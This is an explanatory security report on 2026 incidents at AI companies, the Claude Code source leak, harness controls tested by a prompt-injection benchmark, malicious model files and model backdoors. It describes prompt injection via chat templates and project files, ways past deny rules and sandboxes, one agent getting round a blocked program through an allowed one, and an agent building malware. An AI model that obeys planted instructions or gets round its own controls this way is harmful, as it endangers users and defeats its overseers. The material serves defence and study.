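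The forum accepted image files and passed some of them to an open-source image library with a known memory flaw. According to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), the library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. A specially made image could therefore make the forum's server run the researchers' code.

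They used Claude to write the attack, in a version that Anthropic makes available to qualified security practitioners. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something that worked on their own copy of the forum software but not on OpenAI's forum, which had an extra protection that randomises where data sits in memory. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which got past that protection by the next day. (Deutscher dates these events to June, but the account of the Wall Street Journal's investigation in Mint puts the start on 23 July, and Discourse's fix came on 25 July.)

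The forum server held users' sign-in tokens, which, to the researchers' surprise, also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude* explains that one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. With that employee's account, the researchers could ask ChatGPT to open files there without having to break into GitHub.

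OpenAI's servers checked the tokens, which were genuine but gave too much access to whoever held them. OpenAI fixed this by limiting what forum sign-in tokens allow and cancelling the affected ones. Hacktron says the company confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report.

The repository was called Monorepo. Hacktron says its researchers could read files there but stopped once they realised the data was sensitive, so they could not say for certain what OpenAI used the repository for. To prove they had access, they had ChatGPT submit a proposed change adding the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to two of their accounts to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change.

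OpenAI says that its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. This is consistent with Hacktron's account, which describes what the access made possible rather than what OpenAI's records show. A code change normally shows the lines added or removed, so OpenAI seems to concede that the researchers saw at least some private code, though neither OpenAI nor Hacktron says how much.

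A thief might have taken OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. People familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal that Monorepo contains these secrets, but they did not think it contained model weights. A thief could also have proposed a harmful change to the code, but an employee would have had to accept it, whereas the worm at Mistral could publish directly to customers.

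Hacktron says that its test attack on OpenAI and Discourse took an agent a few days and people a few hours. Its wider research on the image library, which covered several other companies, took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in model use. These figures are the researchers' own and leave out salaries and the skill needed to direct the agent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after this test and its own agents' attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

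### Customer models at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI reported two intrusions in October and November 2026, the clearest recent cases in which intruders reached models as well as code. The company rents out computing power and runs AI models, mostly open ones, for other companies.

At the start of October, someone used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts. The company first said the intruder had read environment variables (settings that often contain passwords) from evaluation jobs, and that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or personal information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later correction, in which Fireworks acknowledged "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as well as to account and billing information.

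Later that month, an intruder reached Fireworks through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. According to Inc. Russia, the provider's security problem began on 23 October, and the intruder used it the next day to enter Fireworks' development systems and run unauthorised programs. Fireworks noticed the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruder still gained access to tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. On 9 November, Fireworks said the compromised material included model weights, datasets and billing information, but no card numbers.

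"Incomplete models" presumably means models that customers were still training. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, many of these were probably modified versions of models that anyone can download. Their value would then lie in the customer's changes and whatever the model had learned from the customer's data. Fireworks has not said whose models they were, and "impact" could mean that an intruder copied the files or only that the intruder could have accessed them.

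Fireworks says the evidence pointed to LLMjacking, in which criminals use or resell access to AI models and processors while the victim pays. The unauthorised programs on its development machines would fit that explanation, so the intruders may not have been trying to take the models.

The damage to customers was more visible. Uber notified nearly 150,000 drivers that the breach had exposed personal data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said an intruder had obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension.

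A hack of Fireworks AI exposed transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant made by Notion, a workplace software company. It affected fewer than 1% of Notion customers' workspaces. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks' developers believed on 2 November that the incident involved only synthetic test data. They warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved, and finalized the list of compromised data on 8 November. By then Notion had disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems, which prevented further losses but could not recover the transcripts already taken.

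### The engineer who copied Google's files

Insiders don't need an exploit to take material their jobs already let them access. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential material about its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied more than two thousand pages of it into a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to the spring of 2023. While still employed at Google, he also discussed a senior post with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

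The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, including its own AI chips, its graphics processor systems, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a network card for moving data between them at high speed. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. He took information about how to build and operate the training and serving systems, which would be more useful to a company building a data centre than to someone trying to remove a chatbot's limits.

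According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Google did not detect these uploads at the time, but it noticed further ones in December 2023, when he was in China. Ding told an investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, and then resigned.

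At the end of that month, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop and searched its records of his network activity, and only then discovered the earlier uploads that made up the larger theft. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was abroad. The FBI searched his home in January 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

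Google had the evidence in its logs for more than a year before anyone had a reason to look for it. Access rules could not have stopped Ding from reading files he needed for his job, but limits on where a company laptop can upload files might have slowed him down.

The Hacker News reports that prosecutors charged a former OpenAI employee in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in the company's San Francisco offices to capture sensitive conversations. No court has ruled on whether he did it.

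### How the cases compare

| Case | Entry point | What the intruder or insider got | What stayed out of reach, and who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, May 2026 | Developer's device, infected in the TanStack campaign | The ability to publish client libraries; some private repositories | Hosted services, user data and research environments (Mistral) |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Two employee devices, infected in the same campaign | Credentials from internal repositories, possibly signing keys | Other code, user data and production systems (OpenAI) |
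| OpenAI, July 2026 (Hacktron) | Image flaw in forum software, then reused sign-in tokens | Access to a private repository; "limited reads" | Model weights (people familiar with the systems) |
| Fireworks AI, early October 2026 | Internal credentials | Secrets, billing information, datasets and incomplete models | Uncertain, since Fireworks revised its first account |
| Fireworks AI, late October 2026 | Outside provider of development machines | Customer files, datasets and model weights | Card numbers (Fireworks) |
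| Google, 2022–2023 (Ding) | An employee's ordinary access | Over two thousand pages on chips and data-centre software | Model weights, which were not part of the charges |

Nobody in these cases had to defeat the protections around a major developer's finished models. The intruders used credentials from a laptop, a forum or a supplier, and Ding used his own. A company that guards its weights well can still lose its source code, its customers' data or control of a published library, because far more people and machines need access to those. Weights can also leak without an intrusion. In 2023, someone passed on the files for Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared with approved researchers.

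The last column deserves the least confidence. Most of it comes from companies' accounts of their own failures, often written within days, and Fireworks had to withdraw an assurance about models and datasets. Mistral closed its investigation two days after publishing its advisory. Its conclusion may well be right, but companies can miss evidence they already hold. Google took more than a year, and needed an outside tip, to notice what Ding had taken, even though the evidence was in its own records.

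## Does reading an AI tool's source code make it easier to attack or copy?

People who obtain an agent harness's source code can search it for flaws or use it to build a competing product. The Claude Code leak offers some evidence on whether having the code makes either easier. Researchers had been finding flaws in Claude Code since 2025, before the leak, and several competitors had already published their own code.

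### The case for secrecy and the reply

With readable source code, an attacker doesn't have to work out each permission check from the compressed program or by experiment. The attacker can also read the engineers' comments. In CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak*, Michael Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, says some comments describe the product's weak points, such as ambiguities in shell commands that can hide a command from the checks. Anthropic had built defences against these problems, but an attacker can use the comments to find where to look for gaps.

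The leaked prompts and loading rules could also help with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a project file or a web page, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from the user. Knowing which files the harness loads automatically and which actions need approval makes such an attack easier to plan. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium says the leak gives attackers "meaningful insight" into how the tool resists abuse, but not a foolproof roadmap.

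The counterargument is that customers could already study the compressed version, and that many rivals publish their source. Zhu and colleagues count 27 of their 40 coding harnesses as open-source, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode. The true number is 26, because they included Claude Code based on an unofficial mirror of the leaked source. The 13 they class as closed include Cursor, Windsurf and Devin. Their list runs to 31 August 2026 and excludes projects left unmaintained for more than a year, so these were live products.

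OpenAI and Google evidently think they can defend a harness that anyone can read. But their engineers know the code will be public and can keep sensitive remarks out of it. Anthropic's engineers wrote their comments for colleagues, so an accidental leak may reveal more than planned publication would.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) applies this principle to Anthropic's product, but dates it to 1898.

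Kerckhoffs made an exception for the key, which must stay secret. If a cipher uses a 128-bit key, someone who knows the whole method still has 2<sup>128</sup> keys to try, and a user whose key leaks can choose another. A permission rule that matches text has no key, so someone who reads a list of forty forbidden commands can look for another command that does the same damage. The rule against `git push` has this weakness because it misses a reworded version of the command. System prompts have a similar problem. A model usually follows its instructions, but an attacker who knows the wording can search for cases where it doesn't.

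Secrecy therefore has some value for these controls, but how much depends on where they run. An attacker can test a harness repeatedly on a private machine to see which commands it stops, so reading the source mainly saves time. A safety classifier on the vendor's server is harder to study this way, because the vendor can watch the attempts and cancel the account. The leak exposed the harness, where secrecy matters less. An operating-system sandbox comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal because it blocks an action however the command is worded.

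### Flaws reported before and after the leak

Public databases give each reported flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Claude Code had many entries before March 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two flaws that the security company Check Point disclosed in February. Both let a malicious project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Four more entries, each scored 7.7, appeared in the first week of February. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) concerns a way to bypass the approval prompt, OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) and *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) concern limits on writing files, and OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) concerns a sandbox escape.

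On 2 April, Adversa AI published the first well-known flaw after the leak. Anthropic had found that very long compound commands froze the interface, so it capped the number of subcommands that Claude Code would analyse. When a command exceeded the cap, Claude Code skipped the user's deny rules and asked for approval instead, without warning that the rules no longer applied. A prompt injection could exploit this. In Adversa's tests, the model refused some obviously malicious commands, but the rules should have blocked them regardless.

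IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reports that the researchers found the flaw by examining the leaked code, which included a comment explaining the cap and describing it as generous. CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) reports that the code also contained a fix that Anthropic had not switched on in public builds. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic's changelog lists a fix in version 2.1.90, dated 1 April, so CSO Online's article of 3 April may have been out of date when it appeared.

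Phoenix Security, which sells tools for managing software flaws, reported three more in *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026). Its researchers say they started on the evening of the leak and reported the flaws to Anthropic within hours. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help narrow more than 100 possible problems from automated analysis to eight hypotheses, then to three confirmed flaws. All three are command injections, in which a program passes outside text to the shell and the shell runs part of it as a command. They are in supporting code that the permission rules for the agent's actions don't cover.

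| Flaw | Made public | Severity | Fixed in | Did the leaked code help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings run commands before the user trusts the project (CVE-2025-59536) | February 2026 | 8.7 | 1.0.111 | No, disclosed before the leak |
| Project settings divert login tokens (CVE-2026-21852) | February 2026 | 5.3 | 2.0.65 | No, disclosed before the leak |
| Deny rules skipped on long commands | 2 April 2026 | "Critical" (Adversa) | 2.1.90, per the changelog | Yes, according to IT Brief |
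| Three command injections (CVE-2026-35020, 35021 and 35022) | 6 April 2026 | 8.6, 8.4 and 9.3 | Not fixed by 3 April, per Phoenix | Yes, according to the finder |
| Sandbox escape through file links (CVE-2026-39861) | 21 April 2026 | 7.7, or 10.0 on an older scale | 2.1.64 | No, fixed before the leak |
| Sandbox escape through file links and git (CVE-2026-55607) | By 29 June 2026 | "Total" technical impact (CISA) | 2.1.163 | No known link |

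The scores for the three injections come from OSV's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), OSV's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, marks the last as disputed. Anthropic closed two of the reports as "Informative". It argued in one case that an attacker who can change the relevant setting on a machine can already run code there. In the other, it said the feature worked as designed and that whoever sets up a non-interactive run must decide what to trust.

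Anthropic's argument is reasonable when a laptop's owner wrote the settings. It is weaker for an automated system that runs Claude Code on changes submitted by strangers, because those changes may include a settings file. Anthropic did treat settings from a malicious project as a security problem in the two February cases, but those flaws bypassed a trust dialog, which non-interactive runs don't have.

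The sandbox escape published on 21 April does not appear to have resulted from the leak, despite its date. *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only versions before 2.1.64 as affected, and the leaked version was 2.1.88. For the later escape, MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) gives the fixed version, and GitLab thanks an outside researcher for reporting it.

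Reading the source seems to have sped up discovery, since outsiders reported at least four flaws within three days. But the flaws were mostly of familiar types. Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, a list of 27 advisories as of July 2026, 12 of them with CVE numbers from 2025, includes many earlier command injections, sandbox escapes and ways past trust dialogs. The comparison is imperfect, because an early version's source had already leaked in February 2025 and the 2026 leak drew many more people to look for flaws. AI tools were also getting better at finding bugs, with or without readable source.

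The leak also helped by putting pressure on Anthropic to deal with a flaw that its own engineers had documented. There is little sign that criminals made much use of the flaws. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, an aggregator's page, listed 34 CVE records by November 2026, and none was on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. That is weak evidence of safety, since theft from a developer's laptop can go unnoticed.

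### What HarnessSecurity-Bench measured

HarnessSecurity-Bench, an October 2026 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests how well harness controls work against prompt injection and similar attacks. The researchers planted malicious material in the files, tools or outside services of each of its 23 coding tasks. In one task, the agent must repair a job scheduler, and the maintenance notes include a false requirement to delete queued jobs first.

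The researchers ran the tasks in six harnesses, all with the same model, GLM-5.2. They turned one control on or off at a time where the harness allowed it, and ran ten trials of each combination, 2,500 in total. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent had done the legitimate work and whether the attack had taken effect, for example by deleting a protected file. The percentages are shares of these checks, not of trials.

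| Control | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Change in legitimate work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve (removes confirmations) | 29.2% | 95.6% | +18.3 |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 |
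| Permissions for outside tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | +0.5 |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | −20.0 |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | −1.9 |

The 29.2% figure with auto-approve off depends on who gives the approvals. In this study, another AI model gave them rather than a person. The loss of legitimate work under project trust came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a project marked as untrusted.

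The results for pattern matching are mixed. The filter looks for wording typical of prompt injections, so it did little against attacks presented as ordinary work instructions. Lists of forbidden commands did much better, but the attackers had not tailored their commands to get around each list, as someone who had read it might. Agents sometimes got around a control even without a tailored attack. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a forbidden program, and the agent then ran it through another program that the rules allowed.

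The benchmark can't show whether open harnesses are safer than closed ones because it included no attacks on the 13 closed products. Claude Code is the only one of the six whose maker did not publish the source, and its results show no simple pattern. Limiting file locations stopped every attack on the open Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude Code, while Claude Code's list of forbidden commands cut attack success from 40% to 5%. A proper test would have two teams attack the same harness, with only one team given the source code.

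The study does show that openness has an advantage for customers. The status of about half the controls in closed harnesses was unclear from public material, compared with only 16% in open ones.

### What the rewrites reproduced

Developers began publishing rewritten versions of Claude Code within days. Sigrid Jin, a student at the University of British Columbia, and Yeachan Heo made one in a few hours with ten AI agents, according to a Yahoo report that SecurityWeek quotes. SecurityWeek gives its size as 512,000 lines of TypeScript in 1,900 files. Those are the figures for Anthropic's original, so the article has probably confused the leaked code with the rewrite. CPO Magazine also mentions copies on GitHub with only slight changes. (Criminals offered fake copies that contained malware.)

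A rewrite reproduces at most the harness, including its tools, permission checks and methods for coordinating several agents, so it still needs a model. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the missing model hardly matters, because a competent team could combine Anthropic's designs with any available model. Neither article reports a test of how well the rewrites work. The rewrites' value depends partly on how much a harness contributes to an agent's performance, which other researchers have measured.

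### How much a harness is worth

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* measures how much individual parts of a harness contribute. The researchers built their own harness and ran it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and with Mistral Medium 3.5. One of their two tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. With every part switched on and a context limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), the four models solved 25.2%, 44.0%, 65.8% and 68.6% of the problems. Changing the model while keeping the same harness therefore changed the score by up to 43 percentage points.

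The effect of each harness part, in percentage points, was:

| Part added | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written plan that the model keeps up to date | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| File and search tools, beyond a plain shell | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Trimming of old context, 128,000-token limit | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +1.2 |
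| Trimming of old context, 32,000-token limit | +11.8 | +30.8 | +49.2 | +51.2 |

The same part of the harness can help one model and slightly hinder another, so no single percentage describes how much the harness contributes to performance. The largest gains came from trimming old context when space was short, which keeps a task from failing when the conversation exceeds the limit. A rival can learn that without leaked code. With more space, most changes to the harness mattered much less than the choice of model, although Mistral's model depended heavily on the extra tools.

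*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code with two open harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, across seven models. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and doesn't trim old context. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The weakest model solved 10 or 11 in Claude Code. Switching harnesses changed the result on about as many problems as rerunning the same harness did.

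On a larger set of easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. But Claude Code led by about two points when both used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so Anthropic may gain something from designing the tool and the model together.

Other researchers have found larger effects. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested ten models in two harnesses and concluded that the harness matters substantially, though unevenly. Liu and Han also found exceptions, including one model that scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. But they point out that most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, so some of the reported gains may be due to chance. One harness in an earlier study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, but that gap is weak evidence of its quality in normal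 use.

A competitor that copied Claude Code would therefore probably solve few extra problems. It might save engineering time, and it would see Anthropic's unreleased features and its methods for coordinating agents, which these benchmarks barely test. It could also study how Claude Code handles context, which affects costs. Liu and Han found that, with the same model and tasks, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in another.

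Competitors can copy a good deal without a leak. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and hook names. Developers need to know both to extend Claude Code, so OpenAI could have learned them the way any user would.

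## How do altered AI components reach users, and what do they do?

An attacker who has altered an AI component still has to get other people to install or load it. Public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face make this easier, because anyone can open an account there and upload files. The type of file determines what the component can do. Some files run code as soon as a program opens them, while others only supply text or numbers to a model.

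### Which files can run code

People generally expect software to run code. A package can do so during installation or, like Mistral's poisoned Python library, when a program first uses it. People may not expect a model to run code, since they think of it as a large file of numbers.

Whether a model file can run code depends mainly on its format. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call other functions, so loading a pickle file can run any code its author included. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models in a pickle-based format that connected the victim's machine to an attacker, who could then control it. Hugging Face's scanner missed both. The files used an unusual type of compression, and someone had deliberately broken the pickle data after the harmful instructions.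 The scanner reported an error at the break but did not flag the code before it. Screenshots suggest that the models stayed online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, thought they were more likely a test of the method than a real campaign.

The Safetensors format is designed to avoid this problem by storing only the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. But a model usually comes with other files, and a configuration file can direct the loader to run Python code from the same repository if the user has allowed it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that used this method to steal credentials before any weights loaded. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, and the test published the agent's keys. Hugging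 Face disabled all 13 related repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no real victims.

GGUF is a common file format for models run on personal computers. One file usually contains the model's weights, some settings and a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The runtime, the program that runs the model, applies the template before every reply. JFrog reports only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF file could run harmful code through its template, and it affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72.

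A template confined by the runtime can still mislead the model. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, as Pillar Security showed in July 2025. The model may then give the user bad advice or, if it controls an agent, propose a harmful action.

| Format | Can loading the weights run code? | Other ways it can carry an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Separate template, configuration and code files |
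| Safetensors | No | Separate template, configuration and code files |
| GGUF | Not through the template in current runtimes | Built-in template; hidden data after the weights |

Configuration files for coding agents can do harm in two ways. Some contain instructions for the model, while others directly start programs such as hooks and tool servers.

### Malware offered as the leaked Claude Code

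Attackers can also offer a fake instead of altering a real component. Within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak, criminals had set up GitHub repositories advertising the leaked source code with "unlocked enterprise features". Trend Micro found some of them near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code source". The criminals used GitHub Releases, where developers publish finished software, to distribute a compressed archive containing a Windows program.

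The program installed two pieces of malware. Vidar stole browser passwords, session tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, while GhostSocks let the attackers send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. The program also turned off several protections in Windows Defender, and it quit if it detected signs of a security researcher's test machine.

Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware. The other 102 may have been harmless copies or projects that used the name for attention. These figures don't show how many people ran the program.

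The fake leak was part of a campaign that had probably been running since February 2026. Trend Micro found 38 archives that imitated more than 25 software brands, including GitHub Copilot and a 3D-printing tool, and all delivered the same malware. When GitHub removed an account, the attackers opened another. The attackers needed only the publicity from Anthropic's mistake, so a leak can harm people who never see the leaked code.

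A similar fake appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing malware. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository became the top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated both numbers. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and it may greatly overstate the number of victims.

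### Five "uncensored" models

An uncensored model is a model altered to refuse fewer requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 of them, some with over a million downloads. They make good bait because the original developers rarely publish them, so anyone who wants one usually has to trust a stranger's version.

Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that a 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The scan checked 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

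Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and contained a Windows trojan, a harmful program disguised as or hidden in something useful. The attacker had attached it after the weights, in a part of the file that runtimes don't read, so the models still worked normally. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model did not by itself infect the computer.

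The trojan, called ollie, could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The attacker uploaded the trojan first and added the trigger later:

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected |
| 22 and 24 | It uploads the two models, with the trojan inside but harmless templates |
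| 26 | It replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart, so that the models start giving users the command |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings; the five models have 2,428 downloads |
| 28 | The count reaches 2,807, and Hugging Face disables the repositories by the end of the day |

The delay was two days for one model and four for the other. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that people who downloaded a model before 26 November received the trojan without the instruction that would lead them to start it, so the delay did not help the attacker infect them unless they downloaded the model again. But it meant that someone who checked the template on 25 November and approved the repository would have missed the attack. Approval should apply to one exact version of a file, because a repository's owner can change its contents.

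The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the harness, or a user prompted for approval, permitted the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

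The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but its text says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some of those downloads came before the templates changed, and others never led anyone to run the command, so the number of infected machines could be far below 2,400. But the count excludes copies elsewhere. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads.

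Five repositories out of 3.27 million isn't an estimate of the share of models on Hugging Face that are malicious, because Düzgün was looking for harmful templates and hidden data in GGUF files. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. The fake OpenAI model used a separate script and the fake Llama model used a configuration file, so neither matched what Düzgün was looking for, and Hugging Face had removed both before the scan.

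ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live trojan files. One version of the trojan was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger than that. A scanner that parses the GGUF layout can instead calculate where the weights end and check for anything after them. Düzgün released one, called gguf-radar, that can also rebuild the file without the extra data and leave the weights unchanged.

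### Wondershare's exposed credentials

The people who downloaded these models chose a file from a stranger, but customers of the software company Wondershare could have received an altered model without making such a choice. In September 2025, Trend Micro reported that Wondershare RepairIt, an app that uses AI to repair photos and videos, contained credentials for the company's cloud storage. Anyone who extracted them could read from and write to that storage.

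The app automatically downloaded and ran AI models from the storage, which also held customers' pictures and the company's software. An attacker could have replaced a model with an altered one, and the app would have downloaded it from the usual place. Trend Micro warned that this could let attackers run code on customers' machines.

Trend Micro reported the exposure but did not report that anyone had replaced a model. The app only needed to download models, so read access would have been enough. Because it also had write access, anyone with the app had a possible way to change what other customers received.

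### Unsafe settings in public repositories

Developers also share the configuration files that set which tools a coding agent starts and which actions it approves. An attacker doesn't need to alter a file that already grants too much access. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often configuration files in public GitHub repositories do this.

They began with 9,295 candidates from sources such as GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. After removing duplicates and repositories with little agent configuration, they had 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were setups that combined several types of component, and 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An automated scanner looked for three security exposures:

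| Exposure | Setups affected | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A tool server's package has no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | A later installation may fetch different code |
| A skill approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) | The agent can do more without asking while it uses the skill |
| Settings allow a broad class of commands | 67 (2.5%) | Malicious instructions may lead the agent to run commands unasked |
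| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) | |

A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through a standard called MCP. Of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% had at least one package without a fixed version. If an attacker publishes a poisoned version of that package, the agent may install it even if nobody edits the configuration file. Fixing the version prevents this, but the package may depend on others that can still change.

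The 15.4% figure counts risky settings, not successful attacks. A developer may have granted broad permissions on purpose and run the agent in a sandbox. Kapner and colleagues did not check which settings were active or test whether anyone could exploit them. Their search also favoured projects that advertise their agent tools, so the figure may not apply to companies' private code.

The study includes several checks on the scanner, but they don't give a complete error rate. A second program gave the same result for 8,435 of 8,547 findings, or 98.7%. But the researchers had written both programs, and both wrongly treated blanket permission to use `find`, a file-search command that can start other programs, as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule does not automatically approve the dangerous uses. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

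One of the researchers also reviewed the classifications by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the 743 that could be matched. Agreement fell to 70.7% on the 157 disputed cases, which an AI model had decided. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.23 for those cases. Overall, 17.9% of setups had a problem, counting certain missing fields and format errors. That figure would have stayed between 17.8% and 18.3% however the disputed cases were decided.

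Nobody checked enough unflagged repositories to estimate how many exposures the scanner missed. Danger is also hard to judge from configuration alone. Another test looked for setups that might send credentials to an outside service and flagged six repositories, but all six were false alarms. In five, the software was using a key with the service that had issued it, and in the sixth, the scanner had misclassified token counting as access to credentials.

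### Behaviour hidden in the weights

An attacker can also train a model to misbehave only in certain circumstances. This is called a backdoor, and the phrase or situation that activates it is the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The models still behaved this way after ordinary safety training.

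File scanners miss a backdoor in a model's weights because the file contains no harmful program. They can find suspicious instructions in a pickle file or unexpected data at the end of a GGUF file, but a backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers in the usual places, and a valid safetensors file can contain them. The backdoor takes effect only when the model runs and encounters the trigger.

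A backdoor also differs from malware hidden in a model's weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of these numbers. Another program has to extract and run such malware, whereas a backdoored model produces the harmful output itself.

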